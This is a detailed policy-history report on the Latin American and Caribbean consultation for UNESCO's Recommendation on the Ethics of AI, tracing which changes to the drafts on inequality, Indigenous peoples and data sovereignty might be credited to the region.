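# The 2020 Latin American and Caribbean consultation on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

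## How UNESCO drafted the Recommendation

On 23 November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an international standard. It has a preamble, four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, such as data, education, gender, health and the environment. In mid-2020, UNESCO invited comments on the first draft from people in each of its regions, including Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments then commented on a later draft and negotiated the final wording, so identifying what the regional participants changed requires knowing who controlled the text at each stage.

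### What a UNESCO Recommendation is

UNESCO sets international standards mainly through conventions and recommendations. Under its *Rules of Procedure concerning recommendations to Member States and international conventions*, states that ratify a convention take on obligations in international law. In a recommendation, the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, sets out principles and norms and invites governments to apply them through legislation or other steps that fit their own constitutional practice. States do not ratify recommendations, so even a government that votes for one makes no binding commitment to carry it out. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference to adopt a convention, but only a simple majority for a recommendation.

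UNESCO's member states do have two procedural duties. Each state must submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the close of the session that adopted it, which in this case meant by late November 2022. It must also report on the action it has taken. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a background paper for the people who were to write the first draft, gives the usual interval between reports as four years. A government could ignore the substance of the Recommendation without breaking any rule, but it would still have to account for its inaction to the other member states.

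UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published edition of the adopted text, contains extensive recommendations to governments. Most of its policy paragraphs open with "Member States should". Under these paragraphs, governments should introduce impact assessments for AI systems, see that people can obtain redress for harm, and protect individuals' rights over their personal data. The text also contains ethical guidance for companies, universities and others who build or use AI, but this guidance reaches them mainly through the laws and policies that governments choose to adopt.

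The operative clause, in which the General Conference recommends the text to states, includes the phrase "on a voluntary basis", which Russia proposed during the 2021 negotiation. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), several other governments thought the phrase superfluous because a recommendation is already voluntary, but they agreed to add it. The phrase made the text sound weaker but did not change its legal force.

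### From the mandate to the May 2020 version

Under UNESCO's procedure, member states first decide whether they want a standard. The General Conference can consider the question only after the Executive Board, a smaller body of elected member states, has examined a preliminary study. A working group of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, a UNESCO advisory body, prepared the study on AI, which appears with the Board's comments in UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019). The Board noted that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all applications of AI. Many of its members favoured a recommendation because it could shape national policy and the follow-up reports would help states share good practice.

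Inequality between countries was on the agenda from this point. The draft resolution that UNESCO put before the General Conference mentioned concern that AI could widen the digital and technological gap between countries, and it listed the transfer of AI technology as one way to address developing countries' concerns. The region also had some representation, as Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner of Mexico's Federal Telecommunications Institute, sat on the working group that wrote the study.

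The General Conference gave the mandate in November 2019, in 40 C/Resolution 37. Member states decided the form of the instrument and the date for a draft, and left the content for later. The date was the earliest possible, because UNESCO's rules bar the General Conference from voting on a recommendation in the same session that decides to have one, and ordinary sessions take place every two years.

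In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General, the head of its staff, appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group (the "expert group"), 24 independent specialists from all of UNESCO's regions. UNESCO had planned to let governments propose candidates, but members of this type of committee serve in a private capacity, not as government representatives. UNESCO told the group that it could independently decide the draft's content and structure, and that representatives of member states would agree the final text in 2021.

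The group moved its work online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In about six weeks, it wrote UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May and called the May 2020 version here. At this stage only the experts could change the wording, with help from UNESCO's staff. According to the cover page, the text did not necessarily represent the views of member states, and the group would revise it based on a public consultation.

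Some of the Recommendation's points about inequality and local knowledge predate the regional consultation meetings, so they did not originate there. In its April background paper, UNESCO listed Latin America and the Caribbean among the regions that were not taking an equal part in the debate on AI ethics, and warned that local knowledge could be neglected as a result. The expert group included the same point in the preamble to the May 2020 version, where it also wrote that AI could deepen existing inequalities and cited the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

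### The consultation and the governments' comments

From June to August 2020, UNESCO gathered comments on the May 2020 version through a public online consultation, workshops run by partner organisations, and online meetings for particular regions or subregions, which this report calls "regional consultations". UNESCO organised these meetings with host countries and institutions, and its 2019 plan provided for participants from civil society and the private sector as well as from governments. Participants could criticise passages or propose alternatives, but the expert group decided what went into the text. UNESCO had instructed the group to revise the draft "so as to reflect the comments" received.

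The group revised the text in August and early September. The result, the September 2020 draft, is UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September. The timetable was tight because UNESCO's rules require the Director-General's preliminary report, which may include a first draft, to reach member states at least fourteen months before the General Conference opens. The 2021 session opened on 9 November, so the deadline was 9 September 2020. UNESCO had to hold a worldwide consultation, and the experts had to work through more than 50,000 comments, in the less than four months between the May 2020 version and the September draft.

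UNESCO then began a second round of comments by sending the September 2020 draft to its member states and asking for written observations by 31 December 2020. Forty-eight member states and two observers replied, many months after the regional meetings had ended. UNESCO records that their replies included concrete proposals for changing the text. The Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, rather than the expert group, spent January and February 2021 working these into a new draft.

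The regional consultation dealt with the May 2020 version and fed into the experts' revision, while governments' formal comments dealt with the September 2020 draft and went to the Secretariat. Readers can easily confuse the two rounds of comments and credit civil society or academic participants with something a foreign ministry asked for. The participants overlapped somewhat, because officials could also take part in the regional meetings. A government could also later take up an idea that a university or civil society group had raised in July, but the government's proposal was still what put the idea before the Secretariat.

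Governments controlled the remaining stages. In April and June 2021, experts named by member states negotiated the text in what this account calls the intergovernmental meeting. At UNESCO meetings of this type, the main participants represent their governments, and each invited government has one vote. Delegates proposed and debated amendments, settling most by consensus. Observers and members of the expert group could speak, but they no longer decided anything. The chair of the group's bureau explained the reasoning behind a recital on law and ethics, but governments still insisted that the wording give human rights law clear priority.

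The meeting produced UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June. The General Conference could still amend the draft and needed only a simple majority to pass it. It adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

The May 2020 version of the preamble refers to the "profound influence" that AI may have on societies. In the September 2020 draft this became a "profound and dynamic impact", and by June 2021 it was "profound and dynamic positive and negative impacts", the wording that was adopted. The experts' revision added "dynamic" at a time when the consultation could have prompted it, while "positive and negative" was added after the draft had gone to governments.

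The date when wording first appeared narrows down who might have asked for it but doesn't identify them. The consultation was worldwide, so new wording in the September 2020 draft could have come from any region, from the online responses, or from the experts themselves. Attributing it to Latin American and Caribbean participants requires separate evidence, such as a record of what they said at their meetings. Wording that first appeared in 2021 is a simpler case because the experts no longer controlled the text by then.

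### Three claims to control over data

The drafting stages are especially easy to confuse on control over data, partly because "data sovereignty" has two meanings. One is state data sovereignty, a state's authority to regulate data generated in or passing through its territory. UNESCO affirms this authority in almost the same terms in paragraph 46 of the adopted text, provided the state complies with international law, and ties the regulation of data to respect for the right to privacy.

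Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge. A people may live in several states and may have good reason to distrust the governments that speak for it abroad. The Recommendation comes closest to recognizing this claim in paragraph 47, on who should take part in governing AI, which calls for "respect for the self-governance of their data" in the case of Indigenous peoples, "where relevant". State data sovereignty is a power of the governments that negotiated the Recommendation and held the votes in 2021, while Indigenous peoples had no votes of their own.

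The right to data protection, by contrast, belongs to an individual and covers data about that person. Under paragraph 73 of the adopted text, people should be able to see the personal data that AI systems hold about them and have it erased, with some exceptions.

Suppose a linguist records the elders of an Indigenous people telling stories and singing ritual songs, and stores the recordings with a foreign cloud company, which then uses them to train speech-recognition software. The government of the elders' country invokes its authority over data generated in its territory, orders the company to return a copy, and puts that copy in an open national archive. It can cite paragraph 75, under which states should promote open data. The people's own council objects to the archive as strongly as to the company, because custom allows only some people to hear the songs and the council wants to decide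 who they are. One elder asks for all recordings of his voice to be erased, but the council would rather keep them because few fluent speakers remain. The company's home state also has a claim, because the servers are in its territory.

Each party has an arguable case, and at least two must lose something. Stronger data protection law would help the elder but would not resolve the rest, because it generally covers only information that can be linked to an identifiable person. If the company removed every name and voice and kept only the patterns of grammar and pronunciation, the elder might have no right left to exercise, but the people would still have lost control over a record of their language. The council's permission also cannot replace the elder's own consent.

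When values and principles in UNESCO's Recommendation conflict, paragraph 11 calls for assessing each case in context, with regard to proportionality and human rights. That would protect the elder's privacy to some degree, but it gives little help in deciding between the government and the council over the archive. The council could cite paragraph 47 in court, but not as binding law.

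## How Latin America and the Caribbean were consulted

UNESCO held a regional forum on AI at the University of São Paulo on 12 and 13 December 2019, a month after the General Conference gave the mandate and before the expert group existed. The forum left a programme, speakers' biographies, a press report and full video recordings, far more than the mid-2020 consultation left.

### The São Paulo forum of December 2019

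UNESCO organised the forum with two Brazilian ministries, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and NIC.br. The committee coordinates internet initiatives in Brazil, and NIC.br is the non-profit that carries out its decisions. According to the concept note, UNESCO's *Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2019), the organisers wanted to inform national AI strategies and encourage thinking about an ethical framework for the region. The event also marked 70 years of UNESCO's Montevideo office. The forum was not an early round of the consultation, since the note does not mention the Recommendation and there was no draft to comment on until the following May.

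UNESCO's *Programme* lists seven panels, on public policy, international cooperation, the elements of an AI policy, Brazil's national strategy, science and the environment, algorithmic transparency and bias, and education. *Regional AI Forum in Latin America and the Caribbean Expands Reflection* (2019), from Cetic.br, the research centre of NIC.br, is the fullest written account of what speakers said.

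Several Brazilian speakers wanted people to keep control of decisions. Marcos Pontes, the science and technology minister, said that AI must stay "under human decision and command". Demi Getschko, the head of NIC.br, accepted that software could help a judge find information but thought it dangerous to let the system decide the case. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge, explained that publishing a program's code might not make it accountable, because a machine-learning system derives its own rules from correlations in data, and people may be unable to put those rules into words even when they can read the code. She wanted developers to build in accountability from the start.

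Officials from elsewhere in the region talked mainly about government capacity. José Antonio Guridi, of Chile's science ministry, described policies to connect companies, universities and the state. Diego Fernández Montero, Costa Rica's chief data officer, wanted a culture of basing public decisions on data. Valeria Jordan, of the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, said countries should consider advances made in richer countries but also their own circumstances.

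Speakers from outside the region made some of the sharpest remarks about unfairness. Sara Rendtorff-Smith of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cited a Michigan system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud that was wrong in 85% of the cases it flagged. Nicolas Miailhe, of the think tank The Future Society, said that existing AI principles lacked geographic diversity and civil engagement.

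The English text of Cetic.br's account is a machine translation, so the wording of the quotations may not be exact. The account is also selective and omits both speakers from Caribbean institutions, Cordel Green of Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission and Erica Simmons of the Caribbean Maritime University. The recordings on NIC.br's YouTube channel can fill these gaps.

### The worldwide consultation of 2020

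UNESCO gives worldwide totals for the consultation on the cover page of the September 2020 draft. The public online consultation drew more than 800 responses. More than 500 people took part in regional and subregional meetings, and about 500 took part in deliberation workshops run by partners. Together these produced more than 50,000 comments. That is almost 30 for each of the roughly 1,800 responses and participants, so UNESCO presumably counted every remark on a passage separately.

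UNESCO's announcement in early September gave somewhat different figures of about 600 submissions and eleven meetings. The lower number of submissions may reflect an earlier cut-off date or a narrower definition of a submission. If everyone who took part in the regional and subregional consultations did so at these eleven meetings, the average attendance was about 45.

The workshop figures differ too. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the Algora Lab ran about 50 workshop activities with 611 participants from 54 countries, according to the Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI*. These differences barely change the estimate of the consultation's overall size. A bigger problem is that none of the totals shows how many participants were Latin American or Caribbean, or how many of the 50,000 comments came from the region.

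UNESCO (2020) issued a Spanish translation of the May 2020 version of the Recommendation, and RedCLARA, a network that connects Latin American universities and research centres, publicised the online consultation. RedCLARA's *Until July 31* (2020) invited civil society groups, companies, scientists and the general public to comment by the end of July. It did not state RedCLARA's own position.

### The Caribbean meeting

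UNESCO consulted the Caribbean separately from Latin America. In July 2020, its Cluster Office for the Caribbean, in Kingston, organised an expert consultation on the May 2020 version. The office serves twenty English- and Dutch-speaking countries and territories, from Jamaica and Barbados to Guyana and Suriname. It does not serve Cuba, the Dominican Republic or Haiti, so the meeting may not have covered the whole Caribbean, despite having "Caribbean" in its title.

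UNESCO wrote in a flyer for a later event on gender and AI that it had held the consultation "to reflect the views of Caribbean Small Island Developing States". The consultation was part of the Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which the office had launched in 2019 to raise awareness of what AI could mean for these countries.

UNESCO announced the meeting around 5 August under the title "Caribbean experts discuss ethics of artificial intelligence to set global norms". IFACCA, the international federation of arts councils and culture agencies, reproduced the opening paragraph, which lists concerns about AI, including "the perpetuation of bias and inequalities", education, freedom of expression, privacy, transparency, and "ownership and access to data". But the paragraph is a general introduction to AI ethics and does not attribute any of these concerns to the people at the meeting.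 They may have raised all of them, or UNESCO's staff may have written a standard list.

The paragraph also gives no exact date, co-hosts, participants or proposals. UNESCO has since moved its website, so an archived copy of the full announcement would be the first place to look for these details. The office's own *Activities Report for the Biennium 2020-2021* (Sánchez-Vegas, Ngome Abiaga et al., 2022) covers the meeting in one sentence, which gives the month and the document under discussion. The report also gives the main findings from two rounds of consultation on schooling during the pandemic, held on 9 and 22 July 2020, including large differences in how well teachers could teach online and worries about how to hold examinations. The office published no comparable summary of the AI consultation.

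Later Caribbean meetings on AI are better documented than the July consultation and easily confused with it. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union's *AI Policy Roadmap* (2022) refers to online consultations from December 2020 to April 2021 on a policy plan for the Caribbean itself. Simmons led three workshops on the plan, for different groups that included officials, companies and civil society. In June 2021 she and Green joined a panel, published as the Carnegie Council's *Ethics, Equality, & AI in the Caribbean* (2021), whose organisers described the region's labour-intensive economies as particularly exposed to automation. No public source places Green or Simmons at UNESCO's July 2020 meeting, so the panel doesn't show what UNESCO heard there. The later meetings all took place after the expert group had finished the September 2020 draft.

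### The Latin American meeting

There is no known public record of the date, host, participants or discussion of a session for Latin America. One probably took place, because UNESCO said it held meetings "in all of UNESCO's regions", but that statement would also be true if the Caribbean meeting were the only one in Latin America and the Caribbean.

The Montevideo office's role is equally unclear. Its director, Lidia Brito, spoke on the science panel in São Paulo, and the office would have been an obvious organiser for a Latin American session. Its archives are therefore worth checking, but none of this shows that it ran the meeting.

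UNESCO or its partners documented other consultations better. Egypt's communications ministry hosted the Arab meeting on 10 and 11 August 2020, with more than 30 experts, according to India Education Diary's *The draft text of the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics*. IRCAI's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* names the organisers of the meeting for UNESCO's Group II, a subregional group of European states. They included Slovenia's education ministry, its national commission for UNESCO and IRCAI, a research centre in Ljubljana. IRCAI also set up a web page for the meeting.

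The UN's own agencies left a fuller record. They discussed AI ethics on 29 July and published a meeting report, the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Session Report* (2020). They also sent the expert group a joint written contribution, the Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*, which lists the bodies that drafted it. Meetings held in the same weeks about the same text could therefore leave a usable record. The thin record for Latin America reflects how its session was written up, if it was, and is not evidence of how much its participants contributed.

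### Regional experts and written submissions

At least two people from the region helped draft the Recommendation. Edson Prestes, a roboticist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, was a member of the expert group, according to the World Economic Forum's *Edson Prestes e Silva Júnior*. He had also spoken on the international cooperation panel at the São Paulo forum. Constanza Gomez-Mont, who founded C Minds, was also part of the drafting group, according to the World Economic Forum's *Constanza Gomez-Mont*. C Minds works on technology and the environment, mainly in Latin America.

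The 24-member expert group may have included others from the region besides Prestes and Gómez-Mont. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) describes its membership as balanced across all UNESCO regions, and a balanced group of that size could easily have had more than two members from Latin America and the Caribbean. Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico, who worked on the preliminary study in 2019, belonged to a different body. Prestes and Gómez-Mont served in a private capacity and had no mandate to speak for the region, and the published drafts do not show which member wrote which passage.

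Written submissions would be better evidence, because they have an author and a date and usually refer to particular passages. Global Partners Digital, a British human rights organisation, published its submission and announced it in *GPD responds to UNESCO consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020). No Latin American or Caribbean organisation is known to have done the same. Some of the 800 online responses very probably came from the region, and an organisation that kept a copy of its response could still publish it.

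### Inequality, Indigenous peoples and data sovereignty

Of these three subjects, inequality is the best documented, though mostly in sources outside the consultation. LACIGF (2019), the region's internet governance forum, warned that automated decisions by governments and companies could lead to discrimination that would "reproduce and deepen" Latin America's historical inequalities (the original is in Spanish). The warning also concerned people's economic, social and cultural rights. At the São Paulo forum, the organisers asked the panel on transparency and bias how AI could narrow the digital divide instead of widening it. In the record of the 2020 consultation, inequality appears only in the opening of UNESCO's Caribbean announcement, without a named speaker. People in the region were clearly worried about it by then, and it would be surprising if nobody mentioned it in July. But the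 May 2020 version already included a warning about it, so a record of participants agreeing would not show that they had added anything.

The 2020 record does not mention Indigenous peoples. They do not appear in the opening of the Caribbean announcement or in the office's sentence about the meeting, although Belize, Guyana and Suriname, all in the office's area, have Indigenous populations. The São Paulo programme had a talk on AI and cultural diversity, but no panel on Indigenous peoples. UNESCO later published a Spanish-language report on AI and Indigenous peoples in Latin America, with a chapter on communication and language preservation and recommendations for governments, technology companies and Indigenous organisations. Its foreword mentions the Recommendation's adoption in November 2021, so the report is not evidence of what anyone said in 2020.

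Data sovereignty is also missing, in both its state and its Indigenous sense. The closest phrase is "ownership and access to data" in the Caribbean announcement. It could refer to a government's power over foreign technology companies, but equally to a patient's right to see a medical file or a researcher's wish for open datasets. In São Paulo the discussion of data was mainly about privacy and personal data. Jasmina Byrne of UNICEF, for example, said that children and their parents did not know how companies used data to profile them for advertising.

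### What a usable record would contain

To trace a change in the Recommendation back to the region, a reader would need to know who took part, what they proposed and how the expert group replied. A list of participants should give each person's country and employer, and say whether officials were speaking for their governments. Proposals are most useful when they include the paragraph number and the suggested wording. "Participants stressed inclusion" could match dozens of changes in the September 2020 draft, but a reader could check in minutes whether a particular phrase had been added to a particular recital. Only the replies could show whether the experts had acted on anyone's request, and whose it was.

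The public record of the Caribbean meeting gives the month, the organising office and the general aim, and describes the participants as "experts", but includes no proposals. For Latin America, even those basic facts are missing. No public document gives the expert group's replies to either region, and the September 2020 draft incorporates the group's decisions without explaining them. The 2021 negotiation is easier to follow because the rapporteur recorded who proposed some of the wording.

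## What changed in the text after the consultation

In one recital of the May 2020 version, UNESCO's expert group wrote that low- and middle-income countries, including some in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Central Asia, were facing "an acceleration of the use of information technologies and AI". It also mentioned small island developing states. It added that the digital economy required "the recognition of endogenous cultures, values and knowledge", meaning those that come from the countries themselves.

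The experts rewrote this recital for the September 2020 draft. In the revised wording, "all countries" face the acceleration, and the resulting challenges and opportunities are important "especially" for low- and middle-income countries. The experts replaced the regions' names with the UN categories of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. The final clause now requires "the recognition, protection and promotion" of endogenous cultures, values and knowledge.

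The September recital now covers Brazil and Mexico only as middle-income countries, because neither belongs to any of the three categories. On the mainland, the categories include Bolivia and Paraguay, which are landlocked, and Belize, Guyana and Suriname, which the UN counts as small island developing states. The Caribbean islands are still mentioned, but less favourably. The May text listed them alongside low- and middle-income countries, regardless of their own income. The September text gives them as examples of such countries, which makes it unclear whether high-income islands like Barbados and the Bahamas are covered.

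The whole region gained the stronger final clause. A government can recognise a culture by mentioning it in a strategy, whereas protecting and promoting it takes laws and money. But the clause is in a recital, so governments aren't asked to do either.

Participants who worked from the Spanish text read a narrower recital. UNESCO's *Primera versión del proyecto de recomendación sobre la ética* (2020) uses the phrase "países de ingreso mediano bajo", which normally means lower-middle-income countries. Brazil and Mexico are upper-middle-income countries, so a Spanish speaker could reasonably have concluded that the recital excluded them.

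The experts also removed the region's name from a second recital, on countries that had been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics. They added that these countries "have their own capacity", so the September wording presents them less as latecomers in need of help. They removed Africa and Central Asia from both recitals too. They may simply have wanted to avoid naming some regions and not others, since the May list left out South Asia and the Pacific.

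The table shows how many paragraphs in each part of the document contain each term. A mention in the policy areas usually matters more than one in the preamble, because governments are asked to act on the policy areas.

| Term | Version | Recitals | Aims, values and principles | Policy areas and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean, as a region | May | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | September | 0 | 0 | 0 |
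| Small island developing states | May | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | September | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Indigenous | May | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | September | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Data sovereignty | May | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | September | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### A test for crediting a change to the region

A change should be credited to Latin American and Caribbean participants only if the wording is absent from the May version and present in the September version, a source from the region asked for it before the experts finished their revision, and no other contributor asked for the same thing.

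The third condition is strict. If Caribbean participants and a UN agency both requested a phrase, the region would get no credit, even though both may have influenced the experts. The region may therefore still have contributed to a phrase that fails this condition, but the possible causes cannot be separated from the record alone.

No change currently meets the second condition, because no proposal from either regional meeting is public. Some changes are still more likely than others to have come from the region. If another contributor's request closely matches the new wording, a newly found regional record would show only that several people had the same idea. But a single dated submission from Bogotá or Kingston could settle whether a change came from the region if nobody else is known to have requested it.

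The rewritten recital on the spread of AI falls somewhere between these cases. No documented contributor asked for the "protection and promotion" of endogenous cultures. A comment from the UN System Chief Executives Board could partly explain the change to the country groups. The Board suggested that the experts consider how far AI had spread in different countries and who controlled it, because ethical problems do not always correspond to a country's income. The experts instead chose standard development categories, which measure neither the spread of AI nor control over it.

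### The joint UN input as a rival source

The UN agencies' joint input is the best-documented alternative explanation for many of the changes. It has 29 numbered comments and is dated 26 August 2020, twelve days before the September draft. In one comment, the UN System Chief Executives Board recommended "data access frameworks that foster better training of AI models". The same words appear in paragraph 27 of UNESCO's September draft, in a sentence that differs from the Board's mainly in using "secure" instead of "trustworthy". Both documents also describe new technologies as providing "new means to advocate, defend and exercise human rights".

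The second match is weaker evidence than the first. The UN agencies linked that phrase to the Secretary-General's Call to Action on human rights, so the experts could have taken it directly from UN material. The sentence on data access is much more specific, so that match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Several changes to structure and wording also fit the agencies' comments. The agencies asked for a shorter list of values, and the experts cut it from six to four. The experts also removed the division of the principles into two groups, which the agencies had found unclear, and replaced "elderly" with "older persons", the term the agencies preferred. But the agencies wanted countries of the Global South to lead international AI governance "rather than merely being included", and the experts wrote only of "active participation" in discussions of it. The September draft mentions leadership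 by people from poorer countries only in research.

The agencies also had unusually direct access to the experts. UNESCO led the group that drafted the joint input, and Gabriela Ramos, its Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, moderated the July meeting, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board. The holder of that post also supported the expert group. This helps explain the close matches, but it also makes the agencies' input harder to separate from the regional consultation as a source of the changes. UNESCO's staff had organised the Caribbean meeting that same month and could have carried a point from there into the agencies' paper.

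### Inequality and access to AI

In May the experts wrote that AI "can deepen existing divides and inequalities in the world". In September they added "within and between countries". The reference to inequalities within countries fits LACIGF's 2019 warning about Latin America's historical inequalities, but LACIGF was not commenting on UNESCO's draft. UN agencies did comment on it, and the UN System Chief Executives Board wanted the policy section to address "economic inequalities both between countries and within countries". The change therefore has no regional request behind it, and the board's similarly worded comment is another possible source.

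The new policy wording in paragraph 51 of UNESCO's September draft matters more than the recital. Under it, governments should be able to assess how AI affects poverty, and should ensure that AI does not widen the gap between rich and poor people or the digital divide "among and within countries". Campaigners in the region could ask a ministry for that assessment. The May version covered digital access and the economic effects of AI, but did not address poverty as directly.

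The biggest change concerned fairness. In the May text, the principle was mainly about avoiding bias, such as racial or gender bias in a hiring system. The UN agencies objected that the passages on fairness and diversity "only mention demographic or social inequalities", and they suggested using the idea of solidarity to support a redistribution of AI's benefits. In the September text, fairness included sharing those benefits locally, nationally and internationally, and the most technologically advanced countries had "an obligation of solidarity with the least advanced". The agencies are the most likely source of this change, and probably would be even if a Latin American submission had made the same request.

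The May version said in general terms that "digital and knowledge divides" needed attention. The experts now specified "access to technology, data, connectivity, knowledge and skills", as well as the participation of affected communities in design. The agencies had listed technology, infrastructure and data, which accounts for part of the new wording but not the reference to communities. The agencies also did not ask for the new duty on governments to show "equity between rural and urban areas". That duty would be as useful in rural India as in the Andes or the Amazon.

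Both versions contain a paragraph against monopolies in AI. The September version adds that governments should assess markets and intervene in them, because poorer countries, including small islands, are "more exposed and vulnerable to exploitation by large technology companies". The agencies had raised both monopolies and countries' unequal bargaining positions.

That paragraph is one of six policy paragraphs in which small island developing states appear for the first time. The others cover international discussions on AI governance, platforms for cooperation, research networks, access to companies' data for scientists, and an international legal framework. This is a real gain for the Caribbean over two mentions in the preamble, though Pacific islands would have benefited just as much. Participants in UNESCO's Caribbean meeting may well have asked for it, but the meeting's stated purpose,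 to reflect such states' views, doesn't show what they said there. The islands also appear each time with the least developed and landlocked countries, which suggests the experts may have inserted a standard phrase wherever poorer countries came up.

People from other regions also raised the gap between countries. India Education Diary reported that Ghaith Fariz, who headed UNESCO's science bureau for the Arab states, said at the Arab consultation that the Recommendation was all the more important because a technological gap separated some Arab countries from the rest of the world. Fariz was a UNESCO official speaking in general terms, and the article does not connect his remark to any paragraph of the Recommendation, but the public record for Latin America contains even less.

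A smaller addition seems more likely to reflect Caribbean input. In the paragraph on jobs, the experts asked governments to assess the effects of AI "with special emphasis on countries where the economy is labour-intensive". The UN agencies had asked for more on labour rights but had not singled out these countries. The organisers of the Carnegie Council's panel also described Caribbean economies as labour-intensive, but nine months after the draft. They may have been repeating something that Caribbean experts told UNESCO in July 2020, or they may equally have read the draft.

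### Indigenous peoples, languages and knowledge

The May version already referred to the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and the experts left that reference unchanged. The consultation therefore cannot have prompted it, although a participant may have defended it.

The number of paragraphs containing the word "indigenous" rose from two to seven, but the change is smaller than that increase suggests, because three of the additions use the same phrase, "national, ethnic, indigenous or social origin", in lists of people whom AI should not exclude or treat as lesser. The phrase also appears in the preamble of the UN's 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which both versions cite. The UN System Chief Executives Board had advised the experts to borrow treaty language when writing about discrimination, and had named Indigenous people among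 the groups that might need a specific mention. These three additions may have come from the region, but there is little reason to prefer that explanation.

The other additions are more substantive. In the May text, governments were to consider using AI to preserve cultural heritage, including "rare languages". In the September text, this heritage included "indigenous languages and knowledge", and the experts called for a participatory approach. They also wrote that AI systems for protecting the environment should involve "local and indigenous communities throughout their life cycle". An Indigenous organisation in the Amazon could cite that sentence against a ministry that built a forest-monitoring system without consulting it.

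Under the 2007 Declaration, Indigenous peoples have a right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, which goes further than participation. The September paragraph on heritage does not include that right. The experts also added "accessibility" to the paragraph's aims, but a community might not want its sacred songs or knowledge of medicinal plants to be accessible.

Indigenous peoples also lost an explicit mention. Under the May text, governments were to ensure that any mechanism for governing AI invited "representatives of indigenous communities", together with women, young and elderly people, people with disabilities and minorities. In UNESCO's September draft, such a mechanism only had to be "inclusive", and no groups were listed. Indigenous peoples are also missing from the stakeholders in paragraph 47 of that draft, though it refers to "marginalized groups, communities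 and individuals". They did gain a place in monitoring and evaluation, but were not expressly invited to help make policy. The experts were probably shortening the text, since the other groups in the May clause lost their mention too and the UN agencies had complained that the policy section was too long and complicated.

The paragraphs on languages and on environmental AI are more likely than the repeated formula to have a regional origin, because the UN agencies did not ask for them. However, no documented source from Latin America or the Caribbean asked for them either. They could also have come from the deliberation workshops, or from online comments by citizens of other countries with Indigenous peoples, such as Canada, Australia and the Philippines. Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020) reports that the workshop organisers went through the changes in the September draft with participants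 at an online meeting that October. Notes from that meeting might show which additions the participants recognised as their own.

### Control over data

In the May 2020 version, control over data meant mostly individual control. People were to keep a right of access to their own data and "the right to be forgotten". UNESCO's experts placed both rights under the same policy action as responsibility and accountability. In the September version, data had its own policy area, and a right to have personal data erased replaced the right to be forgotten.

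This change may instead have come from another region's consultation. Open Net, a South Korean digital rights group, sent the organisers of the Asia-Pacific meeting its *Comments on the first version of a draft text of a Recommendation* (2020), which argued that "privacy deserves a separate policy action" and asked the experts to delete the right to be forgotten. Open Net feared that people could use that right to escape accountability for injustices of "the colonial and dictatorship periods".

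That argument came from Open Net in Seoul, but nothing in its content shows this, and a reader could easily have guessed Argentina or Chile. Crediting Open Net with the changes requires some caution, because the experts dropped the phrase but kept a right to erasure, and the new policy area covers open data and data quality as well as privacy.

Global Partners Digital also wanted governments to pass and enforce data protection laws, and the UN agencies wanted independent data protection authorities, which the September draft includes. Any similar request from Latin America would have been one of several for stronger data protection.

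The term "data sovereignty", applied to states, is absent from the May version and appears twice in the September version. Paragraph 46 defines it, and under paragraph 74 a system for governing data should respect data sovereignty and balance it with "the benefits of a free flow of information internationally". A government could therefore invoke data sovereignty against a foreign technology company, but not to justify blocking all data flows across its borders.

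None of the documented contributions explains this addition, which does not appear in the joint UN input, Open Net's comments, Global Partners Digital's announcement or the report on the Arab meeting. The UN agencies leaned instead towards wider access to good data. The term may have come from Latin America, and the region's submissions to the online consultation would be the obvious place to check. But governments on several continents wanted more control over foreign technology companies in 2020, and officials could join the regional meetings. The expert group could also have added the term itself.

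Communities gained much less. In the September text, the closest wording to Indigenous data sovereignty is a new phrase on protecting privacy "both at the personal and collective level". This could cover information about a people that doesn't identify any individual member, such as the patterns of its language. The experts did not say who would decide on the group's behalf. They also asked governments to promote open data, including open repositories of publicly held data, but made no exception for material a community wants to restrict. Wording on Indigenous peoples' governance of their own data came only in the later negotiation.

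### The list of regional organisations

The addition that looks most like the work of someone from the region is near the end of the document, in a list of organisations UNESCO would collaborate with. The May list had nine entries, including the African Union, the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but no Latin American or Caribbean body.

Seven of the fifteen entries the experts added in September are from the region or, like the Inter-American Development Bank, work mainly there. They include the Caribbean Community, the trade bloc MERCOSUR and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. Five of the other additions are African and one is South Asian, so the experts were filling gaps for other regions too.

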